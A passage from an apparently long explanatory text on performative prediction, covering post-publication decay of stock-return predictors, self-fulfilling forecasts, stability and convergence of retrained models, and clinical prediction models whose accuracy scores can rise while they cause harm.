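|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.582% | – |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.432% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.245% | 58% |

McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that overfitting could explain, because some investors read working papers and started trading before publication. Their minimum estimate for the effect of publication is therefore 58 − 26 = 32 percentage points, or about 43% of the return left just before publication.

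Trading also changed as if investors had read the studies. McLean and Pontiff found that in the original sample, investors already sold short a slightly larger share of a company's stock when a predictor disfavoured it than when the predictor favoured it. The gap was 0.143 percentage points, and it grew by another 0.315 points after publication. After publication, each predictor's returns also began to move with those of other published predictors and largely stopped moving with those of unpublished ones. Overfitting can't easily explain this change, but the same investors trading on many published studies at once could.

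Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which would have helped investors correct mispriced shares whether or not they read journals. To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff compared published predictors with others in the same month. With this adjustment, the total decline after publication was 53%, nearly as large as without it. But the decline before publication rose to about 31%, which leaves about 22 percentage points attributable to publication instead of 32.

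The estimates also depend on which predictors are included. McLean and Pontiff's (2013) draft, which covered 82 predictors, put the declines at about 10% and 35%. Both are much smaller than the published figures, but the 25-point gap between them is fairly similar to the published gap. The estimated effect of publication therefore looks more robust than the estimate of overfitting.

### Did the predictors fade because people used them?

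Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, think overfitting accounts for much less than 26% of published returns. They recalculated 207 predictors from 140 papers and got nearly the same results as the original studies. Returns in the first three years after the original data ended were 26% lower, matching McLean and Pontiff's estimate. But with so few years of data, the decline due to publication bias could be anywhere from zero to 46%. Chen and Zimmermann get a more precise estimate from the strength of the original results. Many were far too strong to be luck, and three separate reviews imply that bias accounts for only 10–15% of published returns. They attribute the rest of the later decline to real changes in the market.

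*Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2018) discusses contrary evidence from Linnainmaa and Roberts, who tested 36 accounting-based predictors on data from before and after the original samples. Returns, adjusted for exposure to the overall market, were about 60% lower in both periods than in the original samples. Nobody in the earlier period could have read the later studies, so overfitting explains most of the decline unless these predictors really did work less well in earlier decades.

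Jacobs and Müller tested 241 predictors of stock returns in 39 markets between 1980 and 2015 to see whether the returns fell after publication. In the United States, they fell by 62% when every share had equal weight and by 66% when larger companies had more weight. None of the other 38 markets had a reliable decline. They think investors corrected mispricing in the United States but left much of it alone elsewhere because arbitrage is harder across borders. When they looked only at large companies, or at predictors with similarly high returns in the United States and abroad, a decline sometimes appeared in other major markets too.

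Overfitting could produce a similar pattern, though. Researchers discovered most of these predictors in American data, so overfitting would have inflated the original American returns but not the foreign ones, and only the American returns would then fall. Jacobs and Müller's best evidence against this explanation is that in foreign markets, after the original samples had ended, the predictors still earned about two-thirds as much as they originally had in America. Nobody had searched those data when choosing the predictors, so overfitting probably explains no more than about a third of the original returns.

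If a predictor's return compensates investors for risk, reading about it shouldn't make them trade it away, because the shares are still risky. But *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) finds that average returns fell by 42% after the original samples, and by 71% for predictors that the original studies had explained by risk. The difference is only marginally significant, but it is a reason to doubt those explanations.

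Most of the predictors' returns have now gone. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, find that the median predictor earned 0.48% a month up to the end of 2005 and 0.19% afterwards. Without the smallest companies, the later figure is 0.07%, which even modest trading costs would wipe out. They conclude that the patterns were real and that investors traded them away. They attribute this to both publication and cheaper, faster trading, but a split by calendar date cannot show how much each contributed. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) warns that falling returns alone don't prove that too many investors have crowded into a strategy.

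These results make old predictors hard to judge on recent data. Chen and Welch find that among larger companies since 2005, the predictors' results vary about as much as they would by chance. Someone who saw only those years could not tell a predictor that never worked from one that worked until people used it. McLean and Pontiff's comparison of three periods is much better evidence of a self-defeating effect than the evidence for the other three models, although the exact share of the decline due to publication is uncertain.

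### Why some models defeat themselves

MacKenzie and Bamford describe three ways in which financial models can be self-defeating. One is hedging, as in portfolio insurance. A hedger can be forced to keep selling as the price falls, or buying as it rises, which pushes the price further in the same direction. Traders call this a "gamma trap", after the Greek letter for how quickly a hedge has to change as the price moves.

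People can also make a model less accurate by gaming it. Before the banking crisis of 2007–08, rating agencies let banks download the software they used to rate packages of loans. Banks could then try different combinations until they found the one that paid the most interest and still got a high rating. Since riskier loans pay more interest, this amounted to finding the riskiest package that would pass. Securities built from risky mortgages defaulted at around a hundred times the rates the agency Standard & Poor's had assumed. MacKenzie and Bamford think the assumptions were defensible given past experience, but became badly wrong because people used them to decide what to put in the packages. The collapse in house prices may also explain some of the error.

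People can also deliberately choose a model whose use makes its own assumptions less accurate. The Options Clearing Corporation, which stands between the buyer and seller of every exchange-traded option in America, requires deposits called margin to cover possible losses. If it calculated margin from a bell curve, one extreme day would sharply raise its estimate of volatility and the deposits it required. The scramble to pay them could make prices more volatile, much as value-at-risk limits can. To make the market safer, the corporation chose a distribution in which extreme days are fairly common, so that one such day hardly changes the estimate.

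Published stock predictors don't fit neatly into any of these categories, and MacKenzie and Bamford expect others to add to their list. Investors make these predictors less accurate by competing to profit from them, but the same kind of competition may have made the Black–Scholes formula look more accurate. Black's pricing service told subscribers to look for two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Each trade narrowed the gap and so helped the formula pass its tests. An investor using a published predictor also narrows a gap by buying what is cheap and selling what is expensive, but the published prediction was that the gap would persist.

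People's attempts to protect themselves can also make a model more or less accurate. A lender who charges a badly rated company more and a fund that sells its shares in a falling market are both trying to avoid losses, but both may make the event they fear more likely. That event would confirm the lender's rating, which predicted trouble, but contradict the fund's formula, which treated a crash as almost impossible.

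## When does a prediction confirm itself, and when does it defeat itself?

A lender who acts on a bad credit rating may make it come true, while investors who act on a published stock predictor make it fail. Two papers from 1954 showed that a forecaster who allows for such reactions can still publish a forecast that comes true, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Morgenstern, who raised the problem in 1928, had thought that these reactions made accurate economic forecasts impossible in general. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied a market in which suppliers' plans depend on the price a forecaster announces. In the other paper, Herbert Simon studied elections, where a forecast can attract voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog.

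### Why a correct public forecast can exist

Let R(p) be the probability of an event when a forecaster announces p. The forecast is self-consistent if R(p) = p.

Let R(p) be the real probability of an event after a forecaster announces probability p. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, then R(p) must equal p for at least one p from 0 to 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's version as a drawing exercise in which you can't draw a line from the left side of a square to the right side without touching the diagonal or lifting your pencil.

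*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a formula that suits Simon's elections, where a confident forecast keeps some of the favourite's supporters at home and tightens the race. If the favourite's chance of winning would otherwise be q, announcing a chance of p changes it to 0.5w + (1 − w)q, where w = 4(p − 0.5)². If q is 90%, a forecaster who announces 90% cuts the favourite's chance to about 64% and looks badly wrong. Announcing about 78% would be accurate, because it would cut the chance to about that figure.

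To find that number, the forecaster has to know how voters will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist that no one can find. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in his model of an economy under uncertainty, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

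Critics have also long disputed the 1954 result's assumption that people respond continuously to predictions. Their best objection is that behaviour can change abruptly. They also object that votes come in whole numbers, but this hardly matters in an electorate of millions. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics who think continuous responses are so unrealistic that the result rarely applies.

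### A response that grows in proportion to the forecast

The simplest continuous response is a straight line. Suppose the event has probability a + bp when the forecaster announces p. Here a is the probability after a forecast of zero, and b is how much the probability rises for each unit that the forecast rises. Setting p equal to a + bp gives the self-consistent forecast:

p = a / (1 − b)

A hypothetical regulator publishes the chance that a small bank will fail within a year. Depositors withdraw their money from banks they think will fail, so b is positive. In this example, a is 0.05 and b is 0.9. The regulator doesn't know this, starts with a forecast of 0, and each year announces the failure rate from the year before, which is retraining in its simplest form. The forecasts rise from 0.05 to 0.095, then 0.1355, and on towards 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The remaining gap shrinks by a tenth each year,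 so the forecast takes 38 years to come within 0.01 of its final value. Each year the regulator finds that the last forecast was slightly too low and raises it, which makes more banks fail.

A warning of traffic jams sends drivers elsewhere, so b is negative. If a is 0.6 and b is −0.5, retraining from a forecast of 0 gives 0.6, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375, alternating above and below 0.4 as the forecasts approach it. A higher forecast makes a jam less likely, but a forecast of 0.4 is correct.

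The number of people who believe the forecast matters much more with depositors than with drivers. If only half as many depositors react, b falls to 0.45 and the self-consistent forecast drops from 0.5 to 0.09. If only half as many drivers react, it rises from 0.4 to 0.48. Palacio-Vera reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which people revise their expectations after each mistake. He calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". Among trackers, the forecaster's main obstacle is credibility. Where there are many hermits, a forecaster who can make a correct private forecast can also make a correct public one, even without knowing how many people believe it.

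The regulator also can't tell from its records how many banks would have failed with no forecast at all. Announcing a failure risk of zero wouldn't settle this, because that is itself a reassuring forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* also has a linear formula in which the forecast pulls the probability away from its underlying value and towards the forecast. Under that formula, the bank example has an underlying failure rate of 0.5, and the early low forecasts saved banks. But the same sequence of forecasts and failures is also consistent with a rate of 0.05 without any forecast, in which case the forecasts caused bank failures.

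### When people act at a threshold

Many decisions depend on whether a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose depositors ignore any forecast of a bank's failure below 0.5 and panic at anything higher, so that the bank's chance of failing is 0.1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.9 otherwise. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are then both self-consistent, much as two credit grades for one company could both be accurate. Both are also calibrated, meaning that banks fail as often as predicted, and both have a Brier score of 0.09. Their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one, although nine times as many banks fail when the forecast is 0.9.

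The forecast a regulator ends up with depends on where they start. A regulator who begins at 0.49 will announce 0.1 the next year and stay there, while one who begins at 0.5 will announce 0.9.

This response has a jump and still allows two correct forecasts, so continuity guarantees a correct forecast but isn't required for one. If the jump goes the other way, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted risk of dropping out is at least 0.5, and this help cuts the risk from 0.9 to 0.1. Any forecast below 0.5 is too low, because the pupil gets no help and the risk stays at 0.9, while any forecast of 0.5 or more triggers the help and turns out too high. If the school keeps retraining its model on the latest results, its forecasts will alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 indefinitely.

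Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters can avoid this problem by randomising. His method efficiently finds calibrated forecasts however outcomes respond to the predictions, provided that the predictions affect only outcomes and not people's features. The school could toss a coin for each pupil and announce either 0.499 or 0.5. The average forecast would be 0.4995, and half the pupils would drop out.

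Of the pupils with a forecast of 0.499, 90% would drop out, compared with 10% of those with a forecast of 0.5. I expect few schools would be satisfied with that.

Perdomo's guarantee covers only checks that treat almost identical forecasts almost identically, so it doesn't rule out errors of 40 percentage points in each half of the class.

### Stable and optimal models

A real model has many parameters and makes a different prediction for each person, so Perdomo and colleagues replace the self-consistent forecast with a more general idea. Recall that Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on data from D, and that a model's performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), is its average error on the data its own use produces. They define two kinds of model:

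- A stable model θₛ has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) of any θ, so retraining leaves it unchanged.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)) of any θ. Each candidate is scored on the data that its own use would produce.

A stable forecast can score much worse than the best one. When an event has probability q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², where lower is better. In the bank example, the stable forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. Announcing 0 makes the failure rate 0.05 and announcing 1 makes it 0.95, and both forecasts score 0.05. Retraining leads to the stable forecast, which has the worst expected score of all possible forecasts.

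| Response to a forecast of p | Stable forecast | Its Brier score | Optimal forecast | Its Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank failures: 0.05 + 0.9p | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 or 1 | 0.05 |
| Traffic: 0.6 − 0.5p | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.425 | 0.239 |
| Panic: 0.1 below 0.5, otherwise 0.9 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 |
| School help: 0.9 below 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | none | – | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The optimal forecasts for bank failures score well because they make the outcome more predictable. They are also slightly wrong, because one bank in 20 still fails after a forecast of 0. Perdomo constructs a more extreme case, in which a calibrated random forecast scores about 0.25 and a forecast of 0 or 1 scores 0.01.

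The same thing happens in milder form when a model distinguishes between people. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a parameter θ sets how far the model's predictions for two groups lie from 0.5. For the first group, the model predicts 0.5 + θ and the event has probability 0.5 + μ + εθ. Here μ is how far the probability would lie from 0.5 without the model's effect, and ε is the strength of that effect. For the second group, the signs are reversed. The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model predicts about 64% for the first group, and the event occurs at that rate. The optimal model predicts 75% and the event occurs only 67.5% of the time, but its Brier score is better, at 0.225 instead of 0.230. Exaggerating the difference between the groups widens it, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

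A developer can check whether a deployed model is stable by collecting data while it is in use, fitting a new model to them and seeing whether the new model does better. Checking whether the deployed model is optimal would require knowing how every other candidate would do on data that don't exist yet. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce give no reason to doubt them.

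### When retraining converges

Retraining settles down if the data don't react too strongly to changes in the model. To make this precise, Perdomo and colleagues call the response ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

The term ‖θ − θ′‖ on the right is the distance between the two models' parameters. W₁ on the left is the "earth mover's distance" between the distributions they produce. If each distribution is a heap of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, counting how much earth you move and how far. So ε limits how much the data can change for each unit of change in the model.

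Two more numbers describe the loss, which is the penalty for an error on a single case. The first, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. The second, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards, like a bowl. A large γ gives the loss a clear lowest point that doesn't move far when the data shift a little.

Suppose two versions of a model differ by one unit. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slope of the average loss differs by at most εβ and the best fit by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this is less than one unit, so retraining brings the two versions closer together. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. After k rounds, the remaining distance is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original distance.

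For a single forecast with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of b, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1. The size of the gap is multiplied by 0.9 each round for bank failures and by 0.5 for traffic, as in the examples. At b = −1 and a = 1, a forecast of 0.2 leads to 0.8 and then back to 0.2, so retraining never reaches the correct forecast of 0.5. With a threshold, no finite ε is large enough, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast can change the probability by 0.8.

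Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how much the loss changes as the data change. The two are therefore close if ε is tiny. For bank failures, L is 1 and the bound is 0.9, which is loose on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Stronger responses

If the response is too strong for the theorem to apply, a stable model may still exist but be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty rises sharply once εβ/γ passes 1. Finding a stable model then becomes as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player in a game can gain by changing only their own. Computer scientists doubt that any fast method exists for either problem. The result holds even for a squared loss and data that shift linearly.

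That difficulty comes from having many parameters. If there were a single forecast and the event's frequency responded continuously to it, a regulator could start by announcing 0.5, then go higher if the event happened more often than forecast or lower if it happened less often, halving the remaining range each time. Given enough data, six announcements would get within 0.01 of a self-consistent forecast.

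Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual assumption of weak, smooth effects "patently false in practice", because doctors and schools often act at thresholds. They look instead for a stable mixture, in which the developer picks a model at random from a set each time and no single model would do better on the combined data. Such a mixture exists however people respond to the predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a developer can reach one by retraining repeatedly on all the data collected so far, then choosing at random among the resulting models. In the school example, the mixture's forecasts would fall just above and below 0.5, so it would be stable but not much use to a teacher.

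Finding a mixture can also take many deployments. Farina and Perdomo's method needs roughly d × log(1/δ) of them, where d is the number of parameters and δ is how far from perfectly stable the result may be. They prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better when δ is small. With 1,000 parameters and a δ of 0.001, that is about 7,000 deployments, ignoring constant factors, and they note that a large social media platform might manage only a few dozen a year. They also show that if εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in a suitable mixture gives a single stable model.

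### What the theory leaves out

The basic theory ignores which models were in use before and assumes that the data settle after each deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a "stateful" version, developed by Brown and colleagues, in which the next distribution depends on both the current model and the previous distribution. Suppose the bank failure rate moves only a fifth of the way each year towards the level that the current forecast would eventually produce. Retraining then closes 2% of the gap each year instead of 10%. After announcing 5%, the regulator would see a failure rate of 5.9% and could easily conclude that the forecast was almost stable.

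Delay can also help. In the example where forecasts swing forever between 0.2 and 0.8, the same slow adjustment would bring them steadily to 0.5.

Another unrealistic assumption is that people react to the model's exact parameters. Loan applicants usually see only a decision or an interest rate. Some later versions therefore let the response depend only on the model's predictions. In "outcome performativity", the response depends only on the prediction for that person, whose features stay the same. This fits a pupil who gets extra help because of a risk score, although Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a school with a limited budget may then have less help for someone else. Other versions allow for several competing models, or for people who lose trust in a model after it makes mistakes.

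The convergence theorem also requires a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks don't have. Still, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports results for retrained language models that resemble those of the earlier work on stability.

The biggest gap is the lack of real-world evidence. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a real distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording the data each one produced. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records, but they simulated how borrowers would react. The theorems show what would follow from a given ε, but nobody has measured ε for a working bank.

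### Reach, shared models and incentives

The theory and the history of financial models suggest four things to look at when judging whether a prediction will affect its own accuracy: how many people act on it, whether they all use the same model, which way they react, and whether they benefit from reacting that way.

A forecast's effect can grow much faster than the share of people who follow it. If a tenth of depositors follow the regulator's forecast, b is 0.09 and the self-consistent failure rate is 5.5%. The rate rises to 9% if half of them follow it, 18% if four-fifths do, and 50% if everyone does. A small pilot would therefore make the forecast look harmless. Portfolio insurance, too, became risky only when many funds used it. Loans are different because a higher interest rate makes a borrower's debt harder to repay regardless of how many others pay that rate. A pilot could reveal that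 effect, although a wider rollout would put it into more of the records.

Using several models weakens the effect only if they disagree. Suppose ten equally popular forecasters publish bank failure risks and depositors respond to the average, so each forecaster has a tenth of the influence. If all ten retrain on the same failure records, they will publish the same number the next year and have the same combined effect as a single forecaster. Similarly, banks with identical value-at-risk limits sell at the same time without agreeing to.

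Whether a prediction confirms or defeats itself often depends on what people gain by copying each other. A forecast that a bank will fail tends to confirm itself because depositors have more reason to withdraw their money when others are doing so. Drivers have less reason to take a quiet road if others take it too, so a forecast of light traffic tends to defeat itself. Buying a share that a published study identifies as cheap also becomes less worthwhile as more people do it, which fits the decline in returns after publication.

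Incentives also affect how long a wrong prediction can last. Traders would undercut anyone who used an option formula that doubled the correct price. A rival lender could likewise undercut a bank that charges some applicants too much. If lending to them at the ordinary rate is profitable, the rival can offer that rate, win their business and show that only 12 in 100 default. But if every lender uses the same risk score, they all charge the higher rate, and nobody has the records of repayment at the ordinary rate that would show the score was wrong.

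## Why can a held-out score rise while a model does harm?

If every lender uses the same risk score, a held-out test can't show that the score is wrong, because the loans that would show it were never made. Developers usually split their records into training and test data at random, so if a model already in use has changed the records, it has changed both parts in the same way. Splitting the records by date doesn't help if both periods come after the model's launch. If the training records predate the launch and the test records follow it, the test score mixes the model's errors with its effects. The test score can then rise because the model did harm or fall because it helped.

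### The same model in two hospitals

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B. Without a model, 30% of group A and 50% of group B die. The hospital introduces a model that predicts exactly these rates and flags everyone in group B as high-risk.

The AUC is the chance that a random patient who died had a higher score than a random survivor, with ties counting half. When a model gives only two scores, the AUC is the average of the share of deaths it flagged and the share of survivors it didn't flag. Here the model flags 500 of the 800 people who die (62.5%) and leaves 700 of the 1,200 survivors unflagged (58.3%), so its AUC is 0.60.

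Now suppose doctors take the flag to mean that treatment is futile. They withhold it, and mortality in group B rises to 70%, so 200 more people die. The model has now flagged 700 of the 1,000 people who died and left 700 of the 1,000 survivors unflagged, so its AUC rises to 0.70.

At a second hospital with the same patients and model, doctors respond to the flag by giving group B better care, which lowers the group's mortality to 30% and saves 200 lives. Both groups now die at the same rate, so the flag no longer distinguishes patients who die from those who survive, and the AUC drops to 0.50, no better than chance.

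| | Before the model | Doctors withhold treatment | Doctors give better care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 2,000 patients | 800 | 1,000 | 600 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Brier score of the original model | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Brier score after refitting | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Predicted and actual mortality in group B | 50%, 50% | 50%, 70% | 50%, 30% |

A random split wouldn't reveal the problem. If the first hospital held back 400 of its new records, it would expect about 60 deaths among 200 patients from group A and 140 among 200 from group B, which again gives an AUC of 0.70.

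The Brier score is no more useful here. A forecast of 50% is equally wrong whether the patient lives or dies, so the original model's score doesn't change. If each hospital refits the model to its new records, both refitted models score 0.21, although 400 more people died at the first hospital than at the second.

A change does show up in two of the table's numbers, the number of deaths and the gap between the original model's prediction for group B and what happened. But a bad flu season or a new drug could also change either number, and refitting the model removes the gap.

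### When does harm raise the AUC?

A realistic version of the first hospital comes from van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A cancer centre wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for those its model predicts will live longest. People with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they stop getting it. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it. The survival gap between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours widens, and the model appears better at distinguishing the two groups.

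The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions this way. The researchers cite small cell lung cancer, where prognostic scores such as the Manchester score are meant to help doctors avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

To work out when this happens, van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple case. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour is growing fast, and each patient either gets a treatment or doesn't. The researchers make three main assumptions:

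- Before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one.
- Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and only one of the two groups is above it.
- The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

Under these assumptions, treatment changes for exactly one group. The AUC rises if that group's outcomes move in the direction of its ranking, for example if the group with the lower predicted survival starts dying more often, and falls if they move the other way. The proof in van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2023 preprint covers every combination of which group's treatment changes and whether its outcomes improve, worsen or stay the same.

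Suppose the model predicts survival, doctors treat only the patients with good chances, and the treatment helps patients with good and poor chances alike. The AUC then always rises, even if the hospital used to treat everyone and the patients with poor chances have lost a treatment that helped them. It also rises if the hospital used to treat no one, in which case the patients with good chances have benefited.

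If the model predicts a bad outcome, such as a heart attack, and doctors treat the high-risk patients with a drug that helps everybody, the AUC always falls. The fall is good news if nobody got the drug before, but if everybody did, low-risk patients have lost a useful drug and are having more heart attacks.

| Whom doctors treat after the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
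|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at highest predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at highest predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

This table doesn't include the model's accuracy on old data. A model with an excellent AUC before launch can do harm as easily as one with a poor AUC, because the harm depends on who gains or loses treatment and whether the treatment works for them.

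The researchers also calculated results for a range of invented populations. Even without extreme treatment effects, some harmful models had a rising AUC, and in some cases it rose by more than 0.1. Because the researchers used no patient data, the calculations show that this can happen under ordinary conditions but not how often it does.

The table alone is not enough to judge a real hospital. Most hospitals treat some patients and not others before they install a model, which breaks the first assumption. A change in the mix of patients breaks the third and can change the AUC by itself. van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for working out afterwards whether a hospital that skipped a proper evaluation may have harmed people, not for evaluating new models.

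They call a model "self-fulfilling" if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, even if outcomes move away from the probabilities it predicted. At the first hospital, the model's ranking of patients became more accurate, but its probability for group B became less accurate because mortality rose from 50% to 70% while the model still predicted 50%.

### Models that stay calibrated

Checking calibration would expose the 20-point error in group B at either hospital. But a model that passes this check both before and after launch can't have changed how many people die.

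van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for their two groups. For each group, the change in its outcome rate is

(change in treatment) × (effect of the treatment)

If the model is calibrated both before and after its launch, its predictions match the outcome rates in both periods, so each group's rate must have stayed the same. This means that for each group, either the treatment didn't change or it had no effect on the outcome.

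The proof assumes there are only two groups, but part of the result holds more widely. A calibrated model's average prediction equals the overall death rate. If the same kinds of patients keep arriving and the model stays the same, its average prediction doesn't change, so the death rate can't change either while the model remains calibrated. Individual patients can still be affected. Suppose group B contains equal numbers of younger and older patients, all with a predicted risk of 50%. If an aggressive treatment cuts mortality among the young to 40% and raises it among the old to 60%, half the group still dies and the model still looks perfectly calibrated.

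The researchers slightly overstate their case when they conclude that a model that stays calibrated isn't useful for treatment decisions, because a treatment can have effects that the predicted outcome doesn't capture. If radiotherapy didn't affect some patients' survival, a model that spared them its side effects would be useful and would stay calibrated.

Something similar may have happened in Wisconsin, where public schools have used a statistical system to identify pupils at risk of not graduating. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied years of field data from the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The system sorted pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. To see whether its warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils who scored just high enough to trigger a warning with similar pupils who scored just too low. The warnings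 may have raised graduation rates slightly, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they had no effect.

Very effective help would have made the predictions look less accurate, so the system's lasting accuracy was no evidence that it was helping, and may even have been a sign that it wasn't helping much.

The researchers also question whether schools need individual predictions, arguing that the state could direct help just as efficiently using information about schools and districts, even if the predictions are highly accurate. A held-out test can't settle this because it measures how well a model identifies pupils at risk, not how much difference that information makes.

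### Models undone by their own success

*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) argues, without reporting a field study, that a medical model, like a school's dropout warnings, will seem to get worse if the treatment it prompts works. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors see a high score and give fluids and hydrocortisone at once. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never drops, and anyone who later compares predictions with outcomes will think the model exaggerated the risk.

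A hospital that sees this apparent exaggeration may retrain the model, which can be worse than leaving it alone. Suppose 40% of patients with certain symptoms would die without an alert, and the treatment that follows an alert cuts this to 10%. A model refitted to the new records will predict 10%. On held-out records from the same period, its Brier score for these patients is 0.09, while the old model's is 0.18, so the hospital switches to the new model. The new model no longer raises an alert for these patients, so doctors stop treating them early. The death rate returns to 40%, and the new model's Brier score rises to 0.33.

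*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem in general. A score that already prompts treatment affects the outcome it predicts. When a new score trained on data recorded under the old one replaces it, the old score's effect on outcomes disappears, so the new score is miscalibrated.

A falling score is not always a sign of success, however. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest success as one possible explanation for results such as a widely used sepsis model's disappointing performance in an independent test. But the model may simply work badly in a new hospital, and its developer has an obvious reason to prefer the more flattering explanation.

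### False alarms that become deaths

A model that causes deaths can also corrupt its own training data. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. If doctors believe the prediction, they may offer palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction then enters the records as correct, and the hospital uses it to train the next version.

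The researchers simulated this with real records of 31,269 intensive-care stays, in which about 10% of the patients died. They trained a model on a tenth of the records and then updated it repeatedly on new batches. Whenever the model flagged a patient who had survived, the simulation changed that patient's record to a death. They left the test records unchanged so they could measure each version's true accuracy. The AUC stayed about the same, but the model wrongly flagged a growing share of survivors.

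The AUC did not reflect the problem because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, and that order stayed roughly the same. But the model was flagging patients further and further down the list. After each update, the researchers reset the alarm cut-off so that the model would flag 20% of survivors in the data collected so far. As more survivors were recorded as deaths, the cut-off had to fall for the model to flag 20% of the remaining survivors.

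A simplified example shows how quickly this could happen. Of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive with ordinary care. The model flags 180 of those 900 (20%), and all 180 die. To flag 20% of the 720 recorded survivors, the hospital has to lower the cut-off enough to catch another 144. When 1,000 similar patients arrive, the model wrongly flags 180 + 144 = 324 of the 900, or 36%. That rises to 49% after another round and 59% after one more. The AUC on correctly labelled patients doesn't change. In this example, the hospital sets the cut-off using only its latest patients. Adam and colleagues found that keeping the original training data slowed the increase.

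In another simulation, a model was updated every year on records covering about two decades. When the model had no influence on the records, updating made it much more accurate than a version trained only once. When its false alarms led to deaths, the version that was never updated did better. A hospital in this position has no good option, because a model that isn't updated slowly goes out of date as medicine changes.

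Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, because in the main simulation doctors believe every false alarm, and every wrongly flagged patient dies. False alarms rose more slowly when the doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. The simulation shows that a model can be dangerous even when its AUC is stable, but it isn't evidence that hospitals are training models on deaths their own models caused.

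### What happens when a hospital retrains its models?

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulates the opposite effect, in which correct alarms save lives. The simulation uses data on 130,000 patients from two large American hospital systems. Its main parameter is the "effective intervention rate", the share of correct alarms that lead doctors to act and prevent the outcome. At a rate of 5%, for example, one in 20 correct alarms prevents a death, and the patient is recorded as a survivor.

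A single retraining lowered the AUC of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from 0.82 to 0.74. Its specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, meaning that it wrongly flagged 73% of survivors, up from 56%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

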